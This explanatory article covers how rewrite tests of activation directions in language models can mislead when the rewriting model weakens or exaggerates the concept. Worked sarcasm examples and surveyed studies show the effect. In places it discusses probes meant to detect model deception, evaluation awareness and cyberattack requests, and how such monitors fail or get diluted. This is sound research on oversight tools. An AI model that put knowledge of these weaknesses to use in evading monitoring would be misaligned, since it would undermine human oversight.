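# How undetected changes of meaning in rewritten text produce false verdicts about activation directions

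## What does a rewrite test of an activation direction measure?

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers in order to predict each next piece of it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of these inner workings, have found that many familiar concepts, such as sentiment or truthfulness, line up at least roughly with particular directions in the space of those numbers. An activation direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept. Using it as a detector takes little compute, because a single multiplication gives a score for how much of the concept a text contains. Developers would like such detectors for lying, or for a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For these uses, it matters a good deal whether the direction follows the concept or only the wording that usually comes with it.

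The rewrite test is meant to show whether an activation direction tracks a concept or the style of the text. The researcher instructs a second language model, the rewriter, to change the style of the texts but leave the concept alone, then compares the texts' scores along the direction before and after. If the scores change, the usual conclusion is that the direction depends on style. That conclusion is reliable only if the rewriter preserved the concept, and rewriters sometimes change meaning along with wording.

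### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. This vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Attention moves information between tokens, so the activation at the last token can reflect the whole text. Researchers therefore often use that vector to represent the text, while others average the activations of all the tokens.

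To build a direction, a researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, runs both groups through the model, averages the activations within each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The direction v is the difference of class means. The projection of a new text with activation h is the dot product p = v·h, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. In two dimensions, for example, group averages of (5, 3) and (1, 1) give v = (4, 2). A text at (3, 2) then has a projection of 16 and a text at (1, 2) has a projection of 8, so the first lies further toward the concept.

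A linear classifier is the other common source of directions. Logistic regression, for instance, finds the weights and cutoff that best predict which group a text belongs to, and the weights form a vector. This vector usually points in a different direction from the difference of means, which ignores how widely the texts scatter within each group, so the direction found for a concept depends on the method. The Fisher discriminant, a classifier with a closed formula, corrects the difference of means for this scatter by using Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within the groups. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions that best pushed the model toward a concept lay closer to the difference of means than the directions that best detected it.

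### How wording gets into a direction

Both recipes use only the labels, so the resulting direction also reflects anything else that differs between the two groups. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that the difference of means keeps "in one mixed direction" every property that systematically separates the groups. The obvious remedy is to use pairs of texts that differ in the concept and ideally in nothing else, as Schouten and Bloem (2025) recommend in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

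Such pairs are hard to come by. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, took more trouble than most: for each of 1,036 concepts a model wrote matched stories with the same premise, characters, genre and language, one for the concept and one for its opposite. Even so, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. A scorer that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs told the two sides apart with a median AUROC of 0.986. (AUROC is the chance that a random text from one side outscores a random text from the other; 0.5 is guesswork.)

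Wording could account for an activation direction, but whether it does has to be tested. For ten concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most telling words with filler nouns and built the directions again. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated; the lowest was 0.78. This is decent evidence that most of these directions do not depend on a handful of words. It is weaker evidence about style in general, because the swap doesn't change tone, sentence length or the rest of the vocabulary.

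Two papers report worse results for other directions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for "this is an evaluation" by wrapping identical task texts in differently worded announcements. Directions from different wordings had a cosine of about 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same wording but separate sets of tasks. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published detectors of truth or deception on three datasets in which truth conflicted with something that normally accompanies it, such as compliance with instructions. Every detector failed on at least one dataset. High accuracy on new texts from the same source doesn't reveal this problem, because those texts contain the same correlations.

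### Changing the wording on purpose

A rewrite test tries to separate properties that occur together in the original texts. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested a detector that used logistic regression on activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite user prompts as benchmark items, for example as multiple-choice questions with four options, while preserving what the user wanted. The detector classed 94.5% of these rewrites as evaluations, but about 0% of rewrites that gave the prompts an academic tone and kept their structure. Devbunova concluded that the detector responds to rigid templates and not linguistic style.

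The 0% is the share of texts whose projections crossed a cutoff. A projection can move a fair distance without crossing it, so the discussion below is about the projections themselves.

### The sarcasm example

Suppose a researcher builds a sarcasm direction from sarcastic and sincere social media posts. *With 1 follower I must be AWESOME :P* (Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) uses a distinction from linguistics between irony factors, which can't be removed without destroying the irony, and irony markers, such as capitals, emoticons and interjections, which only alert the reader to it. A linear classifier that used only markers caught 77% of the ironic tweets in a balanced set, and 67% of the tweets it flagged were ironic. A direction built from tweets like these could therefore pick up the markers as well as the sarcasm.

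To test the direction, the researcher asks a rewriter to make each informal post formal while keeping the sarcasm. The tweet in Ghosh and Muresan's title might become "With a single follower, I must surely be a figure of some renown." The capitals and the emoticon are gone but, on most readings, the irony remains.

Whether it has survived at full strength is another matter. Ghosh and Muresan count hyperbole and rhetorical questions among the markers, and a post can remain ironic without its hyperbole while becoming a good deal less biting. A yes-or-no label misses that, so the example needs a graded scale:

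- c is concept strength, from 0 (no sarcasm) to 10 (as sarcastic as a text can be).
- s is surface style, 1 for an informal post and 0 for formal prose.

People can supply such grades. For the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) had writers rate the sarcasm of their own replies from 1 to 6 and had other people rate the same replies (*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) puts the corpus at around 7,000 replies with their contexts. A rating r on the 1-to-6 scale becomes c = 2(r − 1).

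There is also some reason to expect projections to rise with concept strength. Scherbakov and colleagues built a sentiment direction from one-star and five-star product reviews, and at every layer the average projections of one-, two-, four- and five-star reviews followed the order of their ratings. The one- and five-star averages had to be in that order because the direction was built from those reviews, so the evidence comes from the two- and four-star averages, which fell between them in the correct order.

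### The linear model and its identity

The simplest model that lets a projection depend on both quantities is

p = a·c + b·s + noise

Here a is the change in projection for one extra point of sarcasm, and b is the change when a text goes from formal to informal with its sarcasm held constant. The ratio b/a gives the effect of style in points of sarcasm. If a = 1 and b = 2, making a text informal raises the projection as much as adding two points of sarcasm.

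It helps to see where b comes from. Suppose one point of sarcasm adds a vector u to the activation and informality adds a vector w. If the sarcastic posts in the training set average 6 points more sarcasm than the sincere ones, and the share of informal posts among them is higher by half, the difference of means is v = 6u + 0.5w. The style coefficient is then

b = v·w = 6(u·w) + 0.5(w·w)

The last term disappears if the researcher balances the two groups for style. The other term remains unless u and w are perpendicular, so balanced training texts do not guarantee a direction free of style. Schouten and Bloem describe the same geometry, in which a classifier's direction differs from the difference of means when a second feature lies at an oblique angle to the one of interest. The classifier can tilt away from w, but the difference of means cannot.

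Now take one post before the rewrite, with values c₀ and s₀, and after it, with c₁ and s₁. Subtracting one projection from the other gives the identity on which everything later depends:

**observed change in p = a·Δc + b·Δs + the effect of any other change**

where Δc = c₁ − c₀ and Δs = s₁ − s₀. The middle term is the surface effect, which is what the researcher wants. A move from informal to formal has Δs = −1, so if the sarcasm stays put and nothing else changes, the observed change is exactly −b. With a = 1 and b = 2, an informal post of strength 8 has a projection of 10 and its formal version one of 8, and the drop of 2 is the style coefficient.

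Without those conditions, the researcher has one measurement and at least two unknowns. The measured drop equals b − a·Δc, minus whatever the remaining changes contributed, so reading it as b ignores the other terms. The unintended change Δc is drift, and a given amount of it causes a larger error when a is larger, meaning that the direction responds more strongly to sarcasm. Adding posts averages out random noise, but if the rewriter tends to shift sarcasm one way, the average error is the same with ten thousand posts as with a hundred.

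Some of Devbunova's multiple-choice rewrites at first included answers that nobody had asked for, which is an example of "any other change". The detector classed 55 to 70% of these rewrites as evaluations before a clean-up and 94 to 95% afterwards, so the added answers had hidden a sizeable part of the format effect. Changes in length or topic can distort the result in the same way, and a rewriter that makes a post only half formal breaks the assumption that Δs is −1.

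The identity also covers the reverse experiment, in which the wording stays nearly constant and the concept changes. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the directions track more than surface cues, the study used prompts that, according to Anthropic, differ only in a number, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user reports having taken. Because Δs is close to zero, such a comparison provides evidence about a but not about b.

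### How far to trust a straight line

The linear model is a simplification. A projection is linear in the activation, but it may not rise linearly with the strength of a concept, and a concept may not have a single direction at all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including days of the week, which lie on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) argues that steering a model along a direction often fails because a single direction approximates the target behaviour badly.

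Style and concept may also interact, so that formality lowers the score of a very sarcastic post more than that of a mildly sarcastic one. Language and concept can interact in a similar way. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, the activation difference between a concept and its opposite in Mandarin differed from that in the other four languages by 9 to 12% of the length of the overall direction.

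None of this rescues the test from drift. Let the average projection be any function f(c, s), however curved. A rewrite from informal to formal then changes it by

f(c₁, 0) − f(c₀, 1) = [f(c₁, 0) − f(c₀, 0)] + [f(c₀, 0) − f(c₀, 1)]

The left bracket is the effect of drift, and the right bracket is the surface effect at the original level of sarcasm. The test still measures only their sum. The linear version is more convenient because it uses a single a and a single b for all texts.

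### Four outcomes

A researcher who takes the observed change for the surface effect can be right or wrong in two ways each:

| What is true of the direction | Projections change, and the researcher concludes that it depends on surface features | Projections hold steady, and the researcher concludes that it ignores surface features |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores surface features (b = 0) | **False surface verdict** | Correct |
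| It depends on surface features (b ≠ 0) | Correct | **False invariance verdict** |

Weakening, which is drift that lowers concept strength, can produce the false surface verdict. If the rewrite is less sarcastic, activation along a sound sarcasm direction falls, and the researcher attributes the fall to the change in style. The false invariance verdict requires drift that raises concept strength. If the rewriter replaces dry, understated sarcasm with textbook sarcasm, the gain in concept strength can offset the drop in activation that the formal style causes.

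The table simplifies in one respect, because hardly any direction will have a b of exactly zero. A researcher has to decide how large b/a may be before the dependence matters. A dependence equal to half a point of sarcasm may be harmless in a detector that only needs to separate 2 from 9. A verdict marked correct in the table can also be wrong about the size of the dependence. If b is small and the rewriter weakens the sarcasm, the two effects together give a large drop. A researcher who then reports dependence on style is right that it exists but overestimates it, perhaps by a wide margin.

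## How do language models change meaning when asked to change only wording?

How much a rewriter changes the meaning of a text, and in which direction, depends on the concept and the instruction. Most of the evidence comes from research on writing, text detection and synthetic data, so it concerns the texts and not the activations they produce. It gives a fair idea of which kinds of changes in meaning a rewrite test may encounter, but only a rough idea of their size.

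### Eighty-six student essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest comparison of model edits with human ones. It uses 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their draft after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revise the same first drafts, with and without the comments.

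The models worked under five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, revise for grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. The label "minimal" is misleading, because the paper describes this condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix is to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. That prompt is close to the instruction in a rewrite test, but results from it do not show that models overstep a request for small corrections.

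Abdulhai and colleagues compared meaning by turning each draft into an embedding, a vector from a separate model trained to place texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the two-dimensional plot where no human essay lay. The shared direction is a bigger problem for a rewrite test than the distance, because adding more texts does not average it out.

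Some of this shift probably reflects a more formal, less personal style rather than a change of meaning, since embeddings also respond to style. In their general revisions, the models used 57 to 90% more adjectives and 40 to 60% fewer pronouns, whereas the students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

The instruction also made a large difference. The experts' comments dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, so the conditions without comments are the cleaner test of what a model does when it should only reword. These are the reported shifts for two of the models in one embedding space:

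| Instruction | Expert comments | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | No | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | No | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | Yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expand with more detail | Yes | 0.354 | 0.383 |

Revising for grammar shifted the essays' embeddings about a fifth as far as rewriting did for GPT-5 mini, and about a ninth as far for Gemini. In a second embedding space, adding the comments to the grammar instruction roughly tripled the shift for both models. The paper's claim that even grammar edits significantly alter meaning therefore relies on a condition in which the model also had a list of substantive suggestions. The evidence that plain rewriting changes meaning is stronger, because Gemini shifted the essays almost as far when it rewrote them at the same length as when it expanded them.

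A model can still seriously distort a single claim while editing for grammar. In one of the paper's examples, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude 3.5 Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also dropped "perhaps", which makes the conclusion firmer, and added that America is unready only until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

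The models' revisions used more emotional words. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a lexicon that links English words to emotions, and found 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative words in the models' general revisions. The students' own revisions typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%. The models' increases were even larger without the experts' comments.

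More emotional words don't necessarily make a text more emotional, though. One student wrote about "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber", which GPT-5 mini changed to a "fatal Arizona collision". Most readers would find the student's phrase stronger, but a count of emotional words may well not reflect that.

There is less evidence about stance in the edited essays. The paper gives examples in which a model made an essay more neutral or more favourable to self-driving cars, but no count of how often this happened. Its main figure on stance comes from a separate experiment, in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 worked without a language model and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. GPT-4o judged the stance of each essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of GPT-4o mini than among people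 who wrote without a language model.

That experiment is weak evidence about rewriters. Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to rely on it, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more. The heavy users also let the model write much of the text, which is a different task from rewording a finished essay. The editing results are the relevant ones, but all three rewriters were small, inexpensive models. Stronger models may more closely follow an instruction to preserve meaning.

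### Weakening

Toxicity is the clearest case of weakening. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, each made from the one before. They ran every chain five times with each of six models. Even when they instructed the models to rephrase the text without modifying its meaning, toxicity scores from a trained classifier quickly settled near zero. A rude comment rephrased politely may keep all its factual content, but it is no longer much use as an example of rudeness.

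Other properties behaved differently in the same chains. Positivity, which a standard sentiment tool scored, stayed much as it was under the instruction to rephrase. Reading difficulty survived a single rewrite and changed a lot over many. To compare the properties, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at its start:

final value = I + s × initial value

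If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text toward the fixed point I/(1 − s), and 1 − s gives the strength of the pull. Every combination of model, instruction and property had such a fixed point, but that is not very informative by itself, because noise in the initial scores also lowers s. The differences in strength are more informative, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for positivity, difficulty or length. In two models compared before and after their training as assistants, the training seemed to strengthen the pull on toxicity.

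The same formula has a useful consequence for the sarcasm example. Suppose that a single rewrite follows such a line, with a fixed point at 5 on the ten-point scale and a strength of 0.3. The drift is then

Δc = 0.3 × (5 − c₀)

In this invented example, a biting post at 9 loses 1.2 points, while a mild one at 2 gains 0.9. A rewriter with one consistent tendency can weaken strong posts and strengthen weak ones whenever its fixed point, the score it leaves unchanged, lies inside the scale. Whether posts weaken on average therefore depends partly on which posts the researcher used. Toxicity is simpler because its fixed point is near the bottom of the scale, so rewriting makes nearly every toxic text less toxic.

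Repeated paraphrasing can also weaken claims. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English texts fifteen times in a row. One paragraph called Australia "the best country in the world". The first paraphrase kept the phrase, but by the third the country was "often regarded as the best" and "one of the finest places". In a sentence about 51 senators, GPT-4o mini had changed "steamrolling the opposition" to "dominating the minority" by the seventh round. Each step is a defensible paraphrase of the one before. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, and both changes took several rounds.

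Wang and colleagues measured how much variety language models produce when they paraphrase a text repeatedly, and found surprisingly little. The models soon alternated between two versions instead of moving further from the original with each round. Paraphrases two rounds apart had an average similarity of 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched between models or varied the prompt, and it also appeared when a model converted texts back and forth between informal and formal style.

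Embedding similarity to the original dropped most at the first paraphrase, then held roughly steady or declined slightly. In later rounds, the models mostly swapped synonyms. A rewrite test normally rewrites a human text only once, so it uses the step with the largest drop in similarity.

Even careful editing can weaken concepts that have more to do with the writer than with the subject matter. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had models polish human texts under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase or to improve clarity. The polishing weakened cues to the writers' traits, including personality, political leaning and empathy. The effect was uneven, as the models amplified patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppressed others. A researcher who polishes texts to test a direction for empathy therefore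 has reason to worry that the polishing also weakened the cues to empathy.

### Drift toward typical cases

Sarcasm was one of the first concepts that led researchers to suspect, in early work on synthetic data, that language models prefer textbook examples. In *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write sarcastic and sincere tweets. Three of the researchers then compared hundreds of generated and real examples. The generated ones covered few topics and few kinds of sarcasm, and tended to open with words such as "Oh" and "Wow". When the model wrote several examples at once, the later ones were usually more interesting than the first.

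To see how much this mattered, Veselovsky and colleagues trained classifiers on the generated tweets and tested them on real ones. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which averages a score for each class and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Training on tweets from a simple prompt gave 0.48, and training on real tweets gave 0.60. Training on ChatGPT's sarcastic and sincere rewrites of real tweets gave 0.55, which closed a little over half of the gap. The rewrites were still easy to distinguish from real tweets. A separate classifier labelled 15% of them as real, compared with 4% of the tweets from the simple prompt and 95% of the real ones.

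The problem was worse for subjective concepts. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's text instead of real data lost 6 points of macro-F1 (out of 100) on news topics, 39 on sarcasm and 41 on humour. Including a few real examples in the prompt reduced most of the losses. For irony in tweets, a concept close to sarcasm, the data generated with such examples trained a better classifier than the real data did, with 81.5 points against 72.2.

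These results come from older models, which mostly wrote from scratch. A rewriter has an original to follow, and an understated original may keep it from using "Oh" and "Wow". The 2023 studies make it plausible that rewriters drift toward typical cases, but they don't measure it.

*Reading with Intent* (2025) provides the closest later measurement. It trained a Llama model to rewrite texts so that they express a chosen emotion. Human judges found the target emotion easier to recognise in the rewrites than in the original human texts that expressed it. The rewrites may have been more typical examples of the emotion or just stronger ones, since the judges did not rate typicality and strength separately. The model was also instructed to convey the emotion, so the result does not show that a model exaggerates emotion when asked to change only the style.

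Several other findings point the same way without measuring typicality directly:

- Sourati and colleagues had three models polish 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 research papers, all from before ChatGPT. Across datasets and models, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%. The texts became more alike, at least in style.
- Clinical notes lost specialist content when three models rephrased them for *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026). The new versions often left out medical devices and anatomical locations and brought in more general concepts.
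- Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models alter small computer programs over and over, in chains of 300 steps. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the alterations returned to a program structure that had already occurred. Random alteration by a conventional algorithm did not converge in this way.

The last result is striking because the models had instructions to mutate the programs, and nothing rewarded them for returning to familiar ones. But texts can become more alike by converging on either a typical version of a concept or a bland one, and converging on a bland one would be weakening. Direct evidence of drift toward typical cases would require people to rate how typical each example is before and after a rewrite meant to preserve the concept. Without such ratings, this drift has less support than weakening does.

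### Other side effects

Rewriters also alter properties unrelated to the concept, most obviously length. These alterations belong to "the effect of any other change" in the identity for the observed change in projection. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), research abstracts averaged 189 tokens in the human versions and 143 after a model had rewritten them. The standard deviation fell from 52 to 21, so the rewrites also varied much less in length.

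Models shorten some texts and lengthen others. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had models improve argumentative texts from several collections. Longer texts shrank by 5 to 37% on average, depending on the collection, but a set of very short arguments grew by 40%. The change in length also depends on the model. In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

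Length can also change along with the concept, which makes their effects hard to separate. For *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), Qwen3-32B rewrote neutral sentences to express an emotion while preserving their facts. It often added description, and the emotional versions were longer. If the projections of such texts rise, either the emotion or the added description could be responsible.

Models also drop details. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), they often remove references when they improve scientific prose. Rewriters may also correct typing errors without being asked.

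### The direction of drift is not a fixed property of a rewriter

The chains of Perez and colleagues give the clearest evidence that drift depends on the concept. With the same models, texts and instruction to rephrase, toxicity fell sharply while positivity stayed roughly the same. The student essays may show a sharper contrast, since the models that added emotional words also made some of the essays more neutral in stance, but only the increase in emotional words is supported by numbers. If both findings are right, the same rewriter, given the same texts, could weaken the concept in a test of one direction and strengthen it in a test of another.

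Studies can disagree on the sign of a drift even when they examine the same concept in the same texts. Huber and Niklaus used the same student essays as Abdulhai and colleagues, in all three drafts. Their models, including Llama 3.1 70B, made the essays more negative in tone, according to a sentiment classifier, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that positive words increased more than negative ones. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. Huber and Niklaus also found that a set of short German texts became strongly more positive, although the German sentiment scores had a different format from the English ones. A researcher therefore can't assume that a drift found on one dataset will have the same sign on another.

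Looser instructions generally allow more drift. Perez and colleagues found that the pull toward a fixed point was weakest when models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. This fits the essay results, where telling models to revise for grammar moved the texts far less than telling them to rewrite.

The instructions least likely to change meaning, such as those to correct grammar, are of little use in a rewrite test because they leave the style largely intact. Turning an informal post into formal prose requires reworking most of its sentences, so a researcher who wants a large change in style has to accept an instruction that is more likely to change the meaning.

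How much a rewrite changes meaning can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the original. *DSIPA* (2026) had a model rewrite texts in a low-emotion style, and in emotionally rich contexts the sentiment of human-written texts tended to change more than that of model-written ones. The change of emotion was intentional, so this is not strictly drift, but it suggests that a rewriter that looks faithful on model-written stories may be less faithful on posts by people.

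### Similar embeddings, different concept strength

Much of the evidence for and against the claim that rewriters preserve meaning comes from embeddings. In the tests by Sourati and colleagues, 87% of the embedding similarities between original and polished texts were above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. By that measure, the models had kept the core content, but the same kinds of polishing weakened the cues to authors' traits. An embedding summarises a whole text, and sarcasm may be only a small part of it. A post could therefore lose several points on a sarcasm scale and keep a similarity close to 1 if its topic and most of its content stayed the same.

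Measures of a particular concept are more relevant, but most of these studies use automatic ones, such as a toxicity classifier, a sentiment tool or a count of emotional words. These can respond to wording instead of the concept, which is the same weakness a rewrite test is supposed to expose in an activation direction. If a toxicity classifier relies on swear words, its score falls when a rewriter removes them, even if the comment is as hostile as before. Some of the apparent weakening of toxicity could therefore be an effect of wording on the classifier. Probably not all of it is, because assistants' training discourages hostile output in any wording, but these scores cannot separate that effect from a real drop in hostility. Only *Reading with Intent* used human judgements of the concept itself, and its rewriter was supposed to convey the emotion.

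None of the findings above comes from projecting activations onto a direction. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) came closest. It tracked a model's final-layer activations, as well as embeddings, through ten rounds of paraphrasing, but it measured how far the activations moved, not whether they moved along any concept's direction.

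## How does weakening the concept make a direction look tied to surface features?

Suppose a sarcasm direction, direction A, responds only to sarcasm, not to style. In the linear model it has a = 1 and b = 0, so the correct verdict is that it ignores surface features. A rewrite test will give the opposite verdict if the rewriter makes sarcastic posts less sarcastic while making them formal.

### The false surface verdict in numbers

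The researcher starts with informal sarcastic posts, whose average strength is 6, and informal plain posts, whose average strength is 1. With a = 1 and b = 0, the average projections are also 6 and 1, a gap of 5. The rewriter then makes every post formal. The plain posts stay at 1, but the sarcastic ones fall to 3.5. For the sarcastic posts, the identity gives

observed change in p = 1 × (3.5 − 6) + 0 × (0 − 1) = −2.5

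Direction A's true style coefficient is 0, but a researcher who assumes that the sarcasm stayed constant will read this drop as a coefficient of 2.5. Because the gap between the groups has halved, the researcher would naturally conclude that half of the direction's signal came from informal style. Informal posts with a sarcasm strength of 3.5 would also have an average projection of 3.5, which shows that style contributed none of the signal.

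The size of the loss is an assumption. Toxicity scores fell further than this in Perez and colleagues' rewriting chains, but sarcasm may well survive rewriting better than toxicity does.

Many studies report AUROC instead of average projections. Here it is the chance that a random sarcastic post has a higher projection than a random plain one. Suppose that the projections in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between a random sarcastic post and a random plain one then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, and

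AUROC = Φ(gap / 2.83)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The original gap of 5 gives an AUROC of 0.96, and the gap of 2.5 after rewriting gives 0.81. Direction A used to rank about 4 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, and now it gets 19 wrong.

This calculation assumes that the spread within each group comes from something other than sarcasm, such as topic, so the rewrite leaves it unchanged. If the spread came entirely from differences in sarcasm, and the rewriter halved the distance of every post's projection from 1, the spread would halve along with the gap. AUROC would stay at 0.96 even though the sarcastic posts' average projection had dropped by 2.5. Real posts presumably fall between these two cases, so average projections and AUROC can give different estimates of how much a rewrite changed.

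The formula also suggests that weakening cannot easily explain very large drops in AUROC. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the AUROC of an honesty direction fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. If the spread stayed constant, weakening alone would have to remove more than 90% of the gap to cause this drop.

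### Better directions lose more

With b = 0, the false effect is a·Δc, so it is largest for the directions that follow the concept most closely. Doubling the length of the vector doubles a, but it doubles the noise too and changes nothing of substance. The fair comparison is between directions with the same noise, here a standard deviation of 2:

| a | Fall in average projection | AUROC before | AUROC after |
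|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

None of the four directions responds to style. A researcher who picks the one whose projection falls least will choose a = 0, which can't detect sarcasm at all.

The loss of AUROC, by contrast, is greatest when a is about 0.8. It shrinks again for very strong directions, because the two groups were so far apart that half the gap still separates them well. Ranking directions by how little AUROC they lose can therefore favour either a nearly useless direction or an excellent one.

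Dividing the fall by the original gap makes the comparison between directions fairer, since every direction with a > 0 then loses 50%. The verdict is no more accurate, though, because the researcher still attributes to style a loss caused by the weakened sarcasm.

### Labels and cutoffs

Researchers often check rewrites by asking whether each one is still sarcastic. Suppose the sarcasm in the original posts ranges in strength from 5 to 7, and the rewriter halves each post's distance from 1, so the rewrites range from 3 to 4. If a reviewer calls anything from 3 upwards sarcastic, every rewrite passes, and the researcher can truthfully report that 100% of the posts kept their sarcasm, even though half of the gap has disappeared.

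A pass-or-fail check makes more sense for a concept without degrees, such as whether a program passes a given test, than for sarcasm, which can be mild. Ribeiro and colleagues built directions for whether a computer program is correct, and had a model rewrite faulty programs without changing what they do. They then reran the tests and kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the faulty program it came from.

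A cutoff on the projections causes a different problem, because it can exaggerate a fall. If the researcher sets the cutoff at 3.5, halfway between the original groups' averages, direction A misses 11% of the original sarcastic posts. After the rewrite, the sarcastic posts' average equals the cutoff, so the direction misses 50% of them. Lowering the cutoff to 2.25, halfway between the new averages, would reduce the misses to 27% but cause more false alarms. So much of the increase in misses comes from keeping the old cutoff.

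A small drift can have a large effect on the error rate. For example, a less noisy direction might have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a strict cutoff of 5.5. If the rewriter lowers the average strength from 6 to 5, the share of missed posts rises from 16% to 84%. AUROC stays above 0.999 because the sarcastic posts still score far above the plain ones. With a cutoff of 3.5, the same drift would cause almost no misses. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how far the projections moved.

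### Longer rewrites and averaged tokens

Projections can also fall when a rewriter leaves the sarcasm intact but makes the text longer. This happens when the researcher represents a text by the average of its tokens' activations. The projection is then

p = (1/n) × (v·h₁ + v·h₂ + … + v·hₙ)

where n is the number of tokens and hⱼ is the activation at token j. Suppose that a post has 20 tokens. Four of them carry the sarcasm and score 26 each, while the other 16 score 1, the same as plain text. The average is (4 × 26 + 16 × 1)/20 = 6. The rewriter keeps the sarcastic phrase and adds 20 tokens of courteous padding, each of which also scores 1. The new average is (4 × 26 + 36 × 1)/40 = 3.5.

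This is the same fall as in the weakening example, from 6 to 3.5, but readers might still rate the post's sarcasm at 6. The score depends on length, a surface feature, because it is averaged over tokens. The direction gives the four sarcastic tokens the same score as before, so concluding that direction A responds to formal wording would be a mistake.

In this example, the amount by which a post exceeds the plain level is inversely proportional to its length. If the rewrite is 40% longer, as the rewrites of very short arguments were in Huber and Niklaus's study, the projection falls from 6 to about 4.6. A rewriter that cuts only the plain tokens raises the average. For simplicity, the example keeps the token scores fixed, but in a real model each token's activation also depends on the text before it.

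Dilution can be severe in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear detector that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attack requests and 99.13% of attack requests embedded in long stretches of code, with the same cutoff for both.

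The short and long tests used different requests, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But a linear detector that took the peak of a running average missed only 1.73% of the long prompts, which makes dilution the likely cause. The long prompts were far longer than the requests inside them, so a rewrite that adds a few sentences would cause a much smaller fall.

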